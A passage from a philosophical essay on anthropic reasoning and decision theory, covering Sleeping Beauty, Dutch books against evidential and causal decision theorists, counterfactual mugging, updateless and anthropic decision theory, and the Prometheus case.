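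Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replied that Beauty learns something more specific than White allowed: that the experimenters woke her *today*. He argued that, setting this fact aside, she should treat four possibilities as equally likely, including that the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday. Being awake rules that one out. The other three each gave her the same chance c of being awake today, so the value of c doesn't affect her credences. Horgan conceded that White's case is a difficulty for thirders like Elga, who say that Beauty learns nothing on waking.

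Horgan's reply works if Beauty can sensibly assign a probability to the possibility that it is Tuesday and she is asleep. A halfer may doubt that she can, for much the same reason that some philosophers doubt the imaginary reasoner who doesn't know that it is alive. Barlow's telephone case gives thirders another reply. A caller who finds Beauty awake on Monday should assign heads a probability of 1/2 whatever the value of c, because Monday's device was equally likely to work on heads and on tails.

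Halfers have a similar problem with details that ought not to matter. In *A challenge for halfers*, Beauty's room has a skylight, and each day's weather is equally likely to be any of n kinds, whatever the coin does. A halfer might condition on "I wake at least once in weather like this", which has probability 1/n on heads and 1 − (1 − 1/n)² on tails. The algebra then matches White's with c = 1/n. With ten kinds of weather, her credence in heads falls from 0.5 to about 0.345 as soon as she looks up, whatever she sees. A halfer who treats her waking as a random draw from all her wakings stays at 1/2, but she is then using SSA and has Lewis's problem with Monday.

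Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty has the same effect with colored paper. Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue on the other, and a die roll determines the order. Zhang accepts that her credence in heads should be 1/3 if she sees red and 1/3 if she sees blue, but denies that it should have been 1/3 before she looked, because on tails she sees both colors and so the two cases overlap. The arithmetic is right, but it means that a halfer keeps her credence at 1/2 until she looks at the paper, even though she knows that looking will move it to 1/3.

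### Bets and sure losses

Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by asking which credence would cost Beauty money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, devised one against halfers. On Sunday a bookie offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking he offers one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers both bets fair, so a tiny extra payment is enough to make her accept them. She then loses 5 however the coin lands, because on heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice.

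The bookie mustn't know anything that Beauty doesn't. If he offered the second bet only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer what day it was. Hitchcock solves this by having the bookie take the same drug as Beauty and sleep and wake on the same schedule.

Frank Arntzenius had already seen that a halfer might refuse the second bet because she follows EDT. For her, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, so she expects to lose 20 on tails. The bet is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so she refuses it, and only a halfer who follows CDT accepts.

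The philosopher R. Briggs then devised a set of bets that catches thirders who follow EDT. Zhang gives them as follows, leaving out the sweeteners:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Each waking | −20 | +5 |
| Total from accepting every bet | −5 | −5 |

The Sunday bet is fair, so everybody accepts it with a sweetener. On waking, an EDT thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to win 5 at each of the two wakings if the coin landed tails. She values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, so she accepts it with a sweetener and loses 5 overall however the coin falls. A CDT thirder counts only the payoff of the current bet, so she values it at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 5 = −3.33 and refuses it.

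Let Pr(w) be a world's prior probability, n(w) the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and x(w) what the bet pays there at each waking. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting the bet is the sum of Pr(w) · n(w) · x(w) over all worlds. An EDT halfer includes the factor n by adding up the payoffs of all her wakings, a CDT thirder includes it by raising her credence in worlds with more wakings, and an EDT thirder does both and so counts it twice.

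| Pairing | Weight on a world's payoff, up to scale | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | Pr | 0, accepts | −7.5, refuses |
| EDT halfer | Pr · n | −5, refuses | −5, refuses |
| CDT thirder | Pr · n | −3.33, refuses | −3.33, refuses |
| EDT thirder | Pr · n² | −10, refuses | 0, accepts |

Seen from Sunday, both waking bets lose 5 on average. The Sunday bet just turns an average loss into a certain one.

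*The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) gives another betting argument for a credence of 1/3 in heads, in which Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails, at even odds, every time she wakes. Her expected growth is ½ log(1 − f) + log(1 + f), which is greatest at f = 1/3. An ordinary bettor would stake that much if tails had a probability of 2/3. The argument is good evidence about the odds she should bet at, but an EDT halfer bets at those odds too.

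White's device helps to show that the double-counting comes from worlds in which Beauty wakes more than once. Suppose the device works half the time and the bookie offers Briggs's waking bet whenever Beauty wakes. An EDT halfer now gives heads a credence of 0.4 and expects 4/3 wakings on tails, given that there is at least one. The bet is worth 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 4/3 × 5 = −4 to her, so she refuses it. A CDT thirder also refuses, because the bet is still worth −3.33 to her. An EDT thirder now expects only 1.5 wakings on tails, so the bet is worth −1.67 to her and she refuses too. As c, the chance that the device works, approaches zero, Beauty almost never wakes twice, and all four pairings of decision theory and credence converge on the same betting odds. Dropping the worlds in which she never wakes does no harm here, because nobody bets in them.

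### A world that she should not have dropped

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case in which dropping a world does do harm. Beauty wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's.

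| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 22 if the second coin comes up grey and loses 20 if it comes up opposite. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that loses 24 if the coin came up grey and wins 9 if it came up opposite. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 in all four worlds.

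Suppose she wakes in a white room. She rules out World 4, and the other three are equally likely, since each has exactly one white waking. Halfers and thirders agree about this. If she follows CDT, the bet is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and she refuses. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting here as strong evidence that she also accepts in a black room, because black and white play the same role. The bet is then worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts in white and black rooms alike and loses 2 for certain.

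Conitzer traces the mistake to World 4, the only world in which accepting in a black room loses money. Beauty has ruled it out because she is in a white room, so it is an absent world for her choice. She still cannot safely ignore it, because by EDT's own reasoning, accepting in the white room is correlated with a loss of 24 in World 4. If she kept all four worlds at their prior weight, accepting would be worth −3 and she would refuse.

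Beauty could avoid the sure loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right. Beauty might even have had a brain scan showing that room color plays no part in her decisions. The bets still lead to a sure loss if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

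Conitzer also describes a sure loss that doesn't require a memory drug. Two Beauties with matching psychologies share a bank account, and one wakes in the white room while the other wakes in the black room. They reason in the same way and together lose 2. He admits it is less clear that a sure loss shared by two agents shows either of them to be irrational.

Conitzer's rooms example also weakens Zhang's case for 1/2, which rests partly on the claim that EDT suits Beauty better than CDT. Zhang's main reason for this claim is that on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice, so she shouldn't treat it as fixed. Even if this is right, an EDT halfer still loses money in Conitzer's example.

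### When the safe pairings are safe

According to Conitzer, Briggs proved that no Dutch book works against EDT halfers or CDT thirders, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study general versions of both pairings, with double halving instead of Lewis's halving. They treat each pairing as an equilibrium, roughly a strategy that Beauty has no reason to abandon at any one waking.

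A strategy can meet that standard and still be a bad one. Suppose pressing a button costs Beauty 1, except that on tails she gains 30 overall if she presses it at both wakings. Always pressing is worth 14.5 ex ante. But a CDT thirder who expects not to press at her other waking sees only a loss of 1, so she doesn't press, and her expectation comes true. An EDT halfer presses. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) goes further and describes a sure loss for CDT thirders in a generalized version of the problem. It argues that the loss arises because CDT lets outcomes that Beauty knows to be impossible influence her choice.

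Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2024) proved that EDT with minimal SSA is ex ante optimal under certain conditions. According to DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the proof requires two conditions: agents must choose alike exactly when they are in the same epistemic situation, and each must care about the others' payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's room example doesn't meet the first condition, because the white-room and black-room Beauties choose alike but have different evidence.

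DiGiovanni adds a bet to Carlsmith's coin toss, creating a case that can break either condition. On heads, one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in red can take a bet that wins, say, 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A selfish person who uses minimal SSA still gives heads 1/2 after seeing the red jacket, so they value the bet at +2 and accept. But before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting was worth ½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25 to each person. Someone who updates by SIA gives heads 1/11 and refuses. For them, the bet breaks even at a prize of 10, as the policy does ex ante.

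The update rule that gives good bets depends on whether the agent is selfish and on how closely other people's choices match its own. Stuart Armstrong avoids the problem by having the agent choose a policy without first settling its credence. DiGiovanni, by contrast, finds it bizarrely ad hoc to adjust one's beliefs about a coin to suit one's generosity or decision theory.

### Double-counting and the view from Sunday

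Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a version of the objection that doesn't involve a sure loss. Someone gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, then checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time, and the calculator shows "true". Christiano thinks the person should clearly bet at odds matching 99% confidence, and that betting at 99.9% odds would be very bad.

An agent that updates and follows EDT may take that bet. Suppose 100 copies of the agent each use such a calculator, and it cares about all of them equally. If the statement is true, 99 copies see "true". If it is false, only one does. A bet at 99.9% odds wins 1 if the statement is true and loses 999 if it is false. An agent that sees "true" is 99% confident in the statement and assumes that every copy that sees "true" will bet as it does. It values the bet at 0.99 × 99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 × 999, or about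 +88. Before anyone used a calculator, the policy of betting after seeing "true" was worth ½ × 99 − ½ × 999 = −450. The agent has used the calculator's reliability twice, once to raise its confidence and once to count the copies that will win.

Christiano concludes that an agent following EDT shouldn't update in this way. DiGiovanni replies that how likely a world is and how many decisions in it correlate with one's own are separate facts, and he sees no principled objection to acting on both. He also notes that Christiano is willing to use principles such as simplicity to choose a prior, and asks why similar principles shouldn't help choose an update rule.

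His answer to the sure loss depends on which actions are available. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she sees that taking both of Briggs's bets would cost her 5 and commits to taking only the first. If she can't bind herself, she faces a single bet when she wakes and decides on it using what she then believes. The sure loss comes from a combination of choices that she could never make all at once. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also denies that being open to a sure loss makes Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer, and compares her to someone facing Newcomb's boxes.

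DiGiovanni's answer offers little comfort to Beauty herself, who was there on Sunday, could see the loss coming, and stood to lose her own money. She would have paid almost 5 that day to stop herself from taking the waking bet. The answer has more force for an agent built only after the coin has landed, like the one in the engineer's coin toss, because that agent never had plans that its present choice could upset. DiGiovanni accepts this consequence. He thinks an agent that can commit in advance to paying in such cases should do so, but one that is "born into" the problem should not pay.

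One reader of the post objected that an agent which expects its later selves to update against its wishes will rebuild itself so that they don't. The reader argued that most agents would eventually descend from ones that had done this, and that it would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and that no predecessor has bound him.

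## Choosing a policy without updating on existence

An updateless agent needs no predecessor to bind it, because it never conditions on its own existence. It scores whole policies by the prior:

V(f) = Σ Pr(w) · U(w, f)

The sum runs over every world w in the prior, and U(w, f) is the utility of w if the agent's policy is f. Absent worlds stay in the sum at full weight. Any given agent is absent from nearly every way the world might have gone, but a little algebra shows why the absent worlds don't swamp the rest.

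### Why most absent worlds cancel

Call a world unconnected if it contains no instance of the agent and nothing that matters in it depends on what the agent would do. Nobody there predicts the agent, simulates it or studies its blueprint. The utility of such a world is then the same under every policy. Let q be the total prior probability of the unconnected worlds, and let C be everything they add to the sum. Then

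V(f) = C + (1 − q) · V*(f)

where V*(f) is the expected utility the agent would calculate if it dropped the unconnected worlds and scaled up the rest to a total of 1. C is the same for every policy and 1 − q is positive, so the two calculations rank policies in the same order.

Suppose 99% of the prior probability is on unconnected worlds with an average utility of −500, and that in the remaining worlds one policy is worth 7 and another is worth 4. An agent that counts every world compares −494.93 with −494.96, and an agent that drops the unconnected worlds compares 7 with 4. Both choose the policy worth 7. They would do so whatever number replaced −500, so the choice here doesn't depend on how bad the agent considers nonexistence.

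The result applies only to dropping worlds in which the agent does not exist. An agent that also reweights the remaining worlds by their number of observers, as SIA requires, may well change its ranking, but because of the reweighting rather than the dropped worlds.

A world without the agent can therefore affect the choice in two ways. The policy may affect which worlds contain the agent, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, so that Pr(w) varies with f. Or something in a world without the agent may still depend on the policy.

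That dependence can arise without a predictor. Abram Demski points out in *Geometric UDT* (2025) that an agent's values can extend to other worlds. For example, someone might care about the patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, wherever mathematics defines them, even though no particular world contains them. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If an agent's values also cover what it would have done in other worlds, it may have no unconnected worlds.

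### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin, tells an agent that the coin landed tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

Nesov rules out the usual justifications for paying. Omega will never return, so paying earns no reputation. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract to make itself pay. It also can't justify paying by appealing to a quantum multiverse in which half its counterparts collect the $10,000, because the coin lands tails in nearly every branch.

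Before the coin toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After updating on tails, the agent sees only a loss of $100 from paying. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists CDT and EDT as refusing and UDT as paying. EDT refuses here even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying is still good evidence about what Omega predicted, but the prediction would have earned money only on heads, which the agent has already ruled out.

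Omega needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If it predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy R, paying is better ex ante whenever R is above 0.505. With a perfect predictor, paying is better ex ante whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101.

On heads, Nesov's agent exists and can spend the money. It is absent only in that it never faces the choice. In a variant, nobody ever creates the agent on heads. Omega studies the agent's blueprint and, if the agent would have paid, gives $10,000 to a cause that the agent values dollar for dollar with its own money. This is the engineer's coin toss with larger sums. The table compares it with some similar cases.

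| What happens on heads | Paying, ex ante | Refusing, ex ante | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exists and gets $10,000 if it would have paid | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| No agent; a cause it values gets $10,000 if it would have paid | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| No agent; a cause it doesn't value gets $10,000 if it would have paid | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |
| No agent and no predictor; the valued cause gets $10,000 anyway | $4,950 | $5,000 | Refuse |

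After updating on tails, paying costs $100 in every row. In the last row, the heads world is unconnected, so its $5,000 appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only the $50 cost of paying.

An updateless agent that cares about a cause makes the same choice whether or not it would exist if the coin landed heads, but a purely selfish one does not. The selfish agent pays in Nesov's original case because it would have collected the reward itself on heads. It refuses in the variant because it would not exist on heads.

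### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applies the same approach to problems where the possible worlds contain different numbers of instances of the agent. The agent uses the probabilities that an outsider would assign, and the rest of its decision depends on what it cares about.

His main example besides Sleeping Beauty is the incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two people in separate, identical rooms on tails. The problem is to find the most each person should pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The two people on tails reason identically, so both buy or neither does.

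Selfishness is hard to define here. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either one, so the prior is ¼ for Beauty alone, ¼ for Snow White alone and ½ for both. A "physically" selfish Beauty gives the world with only Snow White a value of 0, because she isn't in it. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty identifies with whoever exists on heads, since that person has the same mind, but on tails she still cares only about her own winnings.

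| What the agent cares about | Value of a policy of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | ½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average winnings | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x | 1/2 |
| Itself, psychologically | ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x | 1/2 |
| Itself, physically | ¼(−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½(1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4 | 2/3 |

An agent that cares only about some cause, and not about anyone's welfare, also pays up to 2/3, because the cause gains twice on tails. These prices match the odds under SIA and SSA, but none of the agents in the table has updated on anything.

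The zero in the bottom row marks a world in which Beauty doesn't exist. Her policy changes nothing she cares about there, so that world doesn't affect her choice. If she drops it and rescales the remaining probabilities, she gets 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, and her highest price is still 2/3. The psychologically selfish agent ends up at 1/2 because she doesn't regard that world as one without her.

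The average altruist's price of 1/2 changes if the agent also cares about other people who exist either way. With N such people, Armstrong divides the gain on tails by N + 2 and the loss on heads by N + 1, so the highest price is (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N). This is 1/2 when N is 0, about 0.57 when N is 1, and about 0.65 when N is 10, and it approaches 2/3 as N grows. SSA's results similarly depend on the choice of reference class, but here the dependence is a familiar oddity of caring about averages.

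Armstrong derives these results from principles about consistent choice. One is that an agent can commit its later self to a decision, provided the later self remembers the commitment and shares its preferences. This covers altruistic versions of Sleeping Beauty, who can decide on Sunday before she is put to sleep. The people in the incubator problem did not exist beforehand, so they could not commit in advance. For them, Armstrong adds a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which identical agents should choose alike in two problems with identical choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems came about. The incubator problem then gets the same answer as a version in which someone existed beforehand and could plan.

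Armstrong supports the principle with a story about memory. Beauty wakes with no memory of anything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her those memories for just long enough to make her decision. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, since nothing in them would bear on the choice. That seems right if the memories hold only facts about the setup, but it is less obvious if they might include a promise, since an agent that never had a past made no promises. DiGiovanni thinks an agent "born into" a problem may act differently from one that could have committed beforehand, and anyone who agrees will reject the principle for this reason.

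The selfish cases also need the principle that agents should choose alike whenever their possible joint decisions and the resulting utilities are the same. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object that treating the two people's decisions as linked seems to assume evidential reasoning.

Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory for agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both buy or both refuse". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true when they both believe it. Identical agents choose alike whatever they believe, so "we will choose alike" is self-confirming for them and "we will choose differently" is not. An anthropic decision theorist adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using the outsider's probabilities.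 Armstrong leaves open how agents with conflicting interests should divide the gains. He claims only that following the theory brings certain benefits, not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

Armstrong applies anthropic decision theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher, assuming one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A philosopher who cares about all of them equally should bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, because every philosopher there gains if the bet wins. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. By Armstrong's definitions, this philosopher must be psychologically selfish, since a physically selfish one would bet at the same odds as the altruist.

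With the Doomsday argument, it is the average altruist who behaves oddly. In the earlier example, humanity has a 10% chance of ending at 200 billion people and a 90% chance of reaching 200 trillion. One ticket pays 1 if humanity reaches the larger number, and another pays 1 on an unrelated event that also has a 90% chance. On Armstrong's formula, the unrelated ticket is worth about 101 times as much to an average altruist, because it can also pay out in the smaller world, where the payout is averaged over a thousandth as many people. The altruist still assigns doom a probability of 10%, even though its bets seem to favor doom.

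Unlike SIA, anthropic decision theory still works when the expected number of observers is infinite, as long as utilities are bounded. But it requires an agent to know quite precisely whom it cares about, including whether it cares about a world that contains its double but not itself.

### The other world isn't real

Somebody facing Omega knows that the coin landed tails. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni says he sees no motivation for deciding as if he didn't yet know this, because the world in which it landed heads "simply doesn't exist". When a reader pressed him, he answered that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix".

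In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter replies by asking the agent to imagine Omega saying instead that the coin landed heads, and that the agent would have received $10,000 if Omega hadn't predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the kind of agent that pays. But that kind of agent pays when asked, so it can't also keep the $100.

DiGiovanni can accept all of this, since he accepts committing before the toss. But he denies that what an agent wants after seeing heads, or before seeing the result, gives a reason to an agent who has seen tails.

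A symmetric version of the game is a stronger challenge to him. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Payers gain $9,900 for certain and refusers gain nothing, so no one can object that the prize is in another world. The case is good evidence that an agent shouldn't ignore what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. It is weaker evidence for refusing to update, because an EDT agent that has seen tails may also pay, taking its payment as a sign that it would have paid on heads.

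The symmetric case also requires the agent to exist in both worlds. In the absent-agent variant, the agent gets no money back in the world where it pays, so its own advantage gives it no reason to pay. It could still pay because it has a preference about worlds it knows are not actual, or because it is convinced that choices should be optimal ex ante. DiGiovanni says he can't call someone with that conviction wrong. That seems fair, though it means that an agent with neither reason to pay makes no mistake that anyone has identified when it refuses.

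### A bad prior stays in force

A second objection is that, even if other worlds count, it is unclear which ones should. Someone in the same discussion invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

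Another reader answered that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is hardly worth considering. Only an updating agent can reason this way, because an updateless agent still uses the p it started with.

Demski makes this the center of *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). His version of No-mega is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward any visitor whose policy is to update. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% probability of ending up there and a 99% probability of living on Earth and meeting Omega. If the lizards' reward is above about $490,000, the agent refuses to pay Omega. It still refuses after years on Earth, when it has no doubt about where it is.

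Agents that must learn about the world need broad priors, which include many lizard hypotheses. Demski concludes that the textbook verdict that UDT agents pay assumes someone has already removed these hypotheses from the prior.

In his second case, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, always citing the same coin toss. The arithmetic never changes, so an updateless agent that pays once will pay every week. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Dai commented that the repeated payments seem fine to him. He also argued that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble with priors, since one of them might give up apples for life because of a strong initial belief in a god who rewards abstainers after death. Demski replied that evidence can weaken the Bayesian's belief in this god, whereas for an updateless agent only the prior probability of the lizards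 ever counts. Demski's argument seems stronger, because although a sensible prior would help both agents, only the Bayesian can use evidence to correct a bad one.

Updateless agents can still act on what they learn when that is part of the best policy, but sometimes it isn't. Demski (2025) shows both possibilities with an AI whose makers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, each with probability 1/2. The AI can find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with the wrong one is worth 0.

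| Policy | Values cover only the actual world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

If people's values cover only the actual world, the updateless AI looks at what people want and provides it. If their values are nosy, so that puppy-lovers also want puppies in the world where people love rainbows, the best policy by the prior is to make rainbows everywhere. The AI then makes rainbows even when it sees that people love puppies, because doing so serves the values of rainbow-lovers in a world it knows isn't actual.

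One reader thought rainbows were the right answer in this case. Demski responded that the even odds represent ignorance about what people really value, and that if they value puppies, the policy is a catastrophe the AI could have avoided.

His remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain. Each hypothesis's fallback is what it would get from an updating agent, and the AI picks the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over those fallbacks. In the nosy case, the fallback policy is to make whatever people turn out to value. No change to that policy helps one hypothesis without hurting the other, so the AI keeps it.

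The same protection can defeat the purpose of being updateless. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in Nesov's game and the fallback is to refuse, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off under the tails hypothesis, so it refuses. It pays only if both outcomes fall within a single hypothesis about a fair coin. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses, which the proposal doesn't settle.

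In a rougher bargaining model from Demski's earlier post, the agent in the repeated game pays on some visits but not all. Omega visits five times, the agent starts with $500, and it maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. The product is 250,000 if it never pays, 4.2 million if it pays once, 6.15 million if it pays twice and 6.1 million if it pays three times, so it should pay twice. But this assumes that the tails side gets nothing if bargaining fails. If that side could insist on keeping its $500, the agent would never pay.

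Demski also addressed the argument that agents that update will modify themselves to stop updating. He replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own decision rule either, and that one with a broad, foolish prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results on when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their decision rule.

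One reader of the 2024 post doubted that a person's choice to program an AI to take some action has the same correlations as the AI's own choice a thousand years later, on a computer the size of Jupiter. If the correlations differ, the earlier agent may not want its successor to reason as it does. Demski agreed that ruling out such a difference is a big assumption, but thought that any proof of this kind would need something like it.

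### Which moment supplies the prior?

Even sensible opinions change over time, so an updateless agent must decide which ones to keep using. DiGiovanni holds that someone who becomes updateless should use the probabilities they have at that moment. In the comments, Dai imagined a person who resolves today to become updateless, using today's prior, once the philosophy is settled. When that day comes, the person might realize that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updatelessness, and wonder why they shouldn't use their prior from that age instead. DiGiovanni again answered that a hypothetical predecessor's perspective isn't his.

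Demski takes the difficulty as a reason to keep the prior open to revision. Suppose engineers want to give an AI the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, but the AI could tell better than they can which is correct. They would surely want it to do so and switch to that prior. He argues that people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general idea as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on the evidence. In the original proposal, an agent revised its prior when it became aware of new possibilities or changed its mind about how to set priors.

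A reader objected that this still doesn't escape the dilemma. An agent that faces five such choices can update for some and not for others, but for each one it must either use the information or ignore it. Demski was content with that, since paying some of the time would gain part of the benefit without giving up too much in any one world.

Demski notes that in Nesov's problem, the theorist writes down a prior that gives heads an even chance. An agent that might never have existed would get its prior from its builder. Suppose Omega's coin decides whether an engineer builds such an agent, and the engineer writes its prior before the toss. The agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 and pays. If the engineer instead writes the prior after glimpsing the coin, and gives heads a probability of only 1 in 200, paying has an expected value of $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50 under that prior, so the agent refuses.

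## Choices that bear on whether the agent was created

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin, and the agent's choice does not affect how it lands. But when an engineer builds an agent only if she expects it to pay, the agent's prior chance of existing, p(a) in the earlier formula, varies with its choice.

### The Prometheus case

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Omega shows someone two boxes, each holding $100. The person may take both boxes or only Box B, and the choice has no further consequences. Omega adds that this person came from one of Prometheus's blueprints. Prometheus predicted how each embryo would choose in this situation and created only those he expected to take just Box B. His predictions were very accurate but not perfect.

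A CDT agent takes both boxes, because that causes it to get $200 instead of $100. An EDT agent that has updated on its existence does the same. Taking both boxes would normally be evidence that Prometheus had rejected its blueprint, but the agent already knows that he didn't, so it can only learn that he guessed wrong.

UDT and FDT agents still count the worlds where Prometheus never made them. Let p be his accuracy with both kinds of chooser and V the value of existing, apart from the money. If absence is worth 0, the two policies are worth

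One box: p(V + 100)

Both boxes: (1 − p)(V + 200)

If p is 0.9 and V is 1,000, taking one box is worth 990 and taking both is worth 120. If p is 0.6 and V is 0, taking one box is worth 60 and taking both is worth 80, so even a UDT agent takes both. For any p above one half, taking one box is better when V exceeds (200 − 300p)/(2p − 1). That threshold is 100 when p is 0.6 and −87.5 when p is 0.9. An agent could therefore find existence slightly bad in itself and still take one box, because it gets money only if it exists.

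One reader of the post at first concluded that a UDT agent should take both boxes whatever V is, because every copy that faces the choice would get $200 instead of $100, and the copies that Prometheus never made would get nothing either way. The reader then noticed that this calculation is likely flawed because it treats the set of created copies as fixed, even though Prometheus decided whom to create by predicting their choices.

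The closest standard case is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the other only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, and FDT agents take only the one with the million. Schwarz notes that FDT agents generally find the million, while CDT and EDT agents generally don't.

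Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box in the transparent case. First, CDT and EDT agents would commit to it if someone warned them in advance. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, which is odd, since information shouldn't harm a rational agent. Third, one-boxers end up richer, as in the standard problem. The first two arguments don't apply to Prometheus, because nobody could have warned the agent before it existed, and a blindfold can't keep the agent from knowing that it exists.

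The third argument carries over only if the average includes people who never lived. Suppose Prometheus reads 1,000 blueprints of one-boxers and 1,000 of two-boxers, with 90% accuracy. He creates 900 one-boxers, who get $100 each, and 100 two-boxers, who get $200 each. Among the living, the two-boxers are therefore richer, whereas in Newcomb's problem the one-boxers are visibly richer. One-boxers do better here only if we count every blueprint, in which case they average $90 to the two-boxers' $20 and are much more likely to be alive.

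The verdict is harder to accept when the creator asks for more than $100. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid discusses a creator who makes only people he expects to cut off their own legs. If a life without legs is worth 600, a life with them 1,000 and not existing 0, and the creator is right 99% of the time, a policy of cutting is worth 594 and a policy of refusing is worth 10. An FDT agent therefore cuts off its legs. omnizoid finds this absurd, because people who already exist have no chance of not existing, whatever they do next.

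Heighn, whom omnizoid is answering, replies that the decision procedure runs twice, first in the creator's head. That explains how the choice is connected to the agent's creation, but omnizoid accepts the connection and denies only that a living person has any reason to act on it.

In a similar case from *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people it expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit. This case is easier for a defender of FDT, because the sleepers existed beforehand. Anyone who had heard about the predictor before falling asleep and badly wanted to wake up would have had a causal reason to commit to cutting off the leg. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes such choices as cooperating with one's past self, but the people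 Prometheus made have no past self to cooperate with.

### Evolution as the creator

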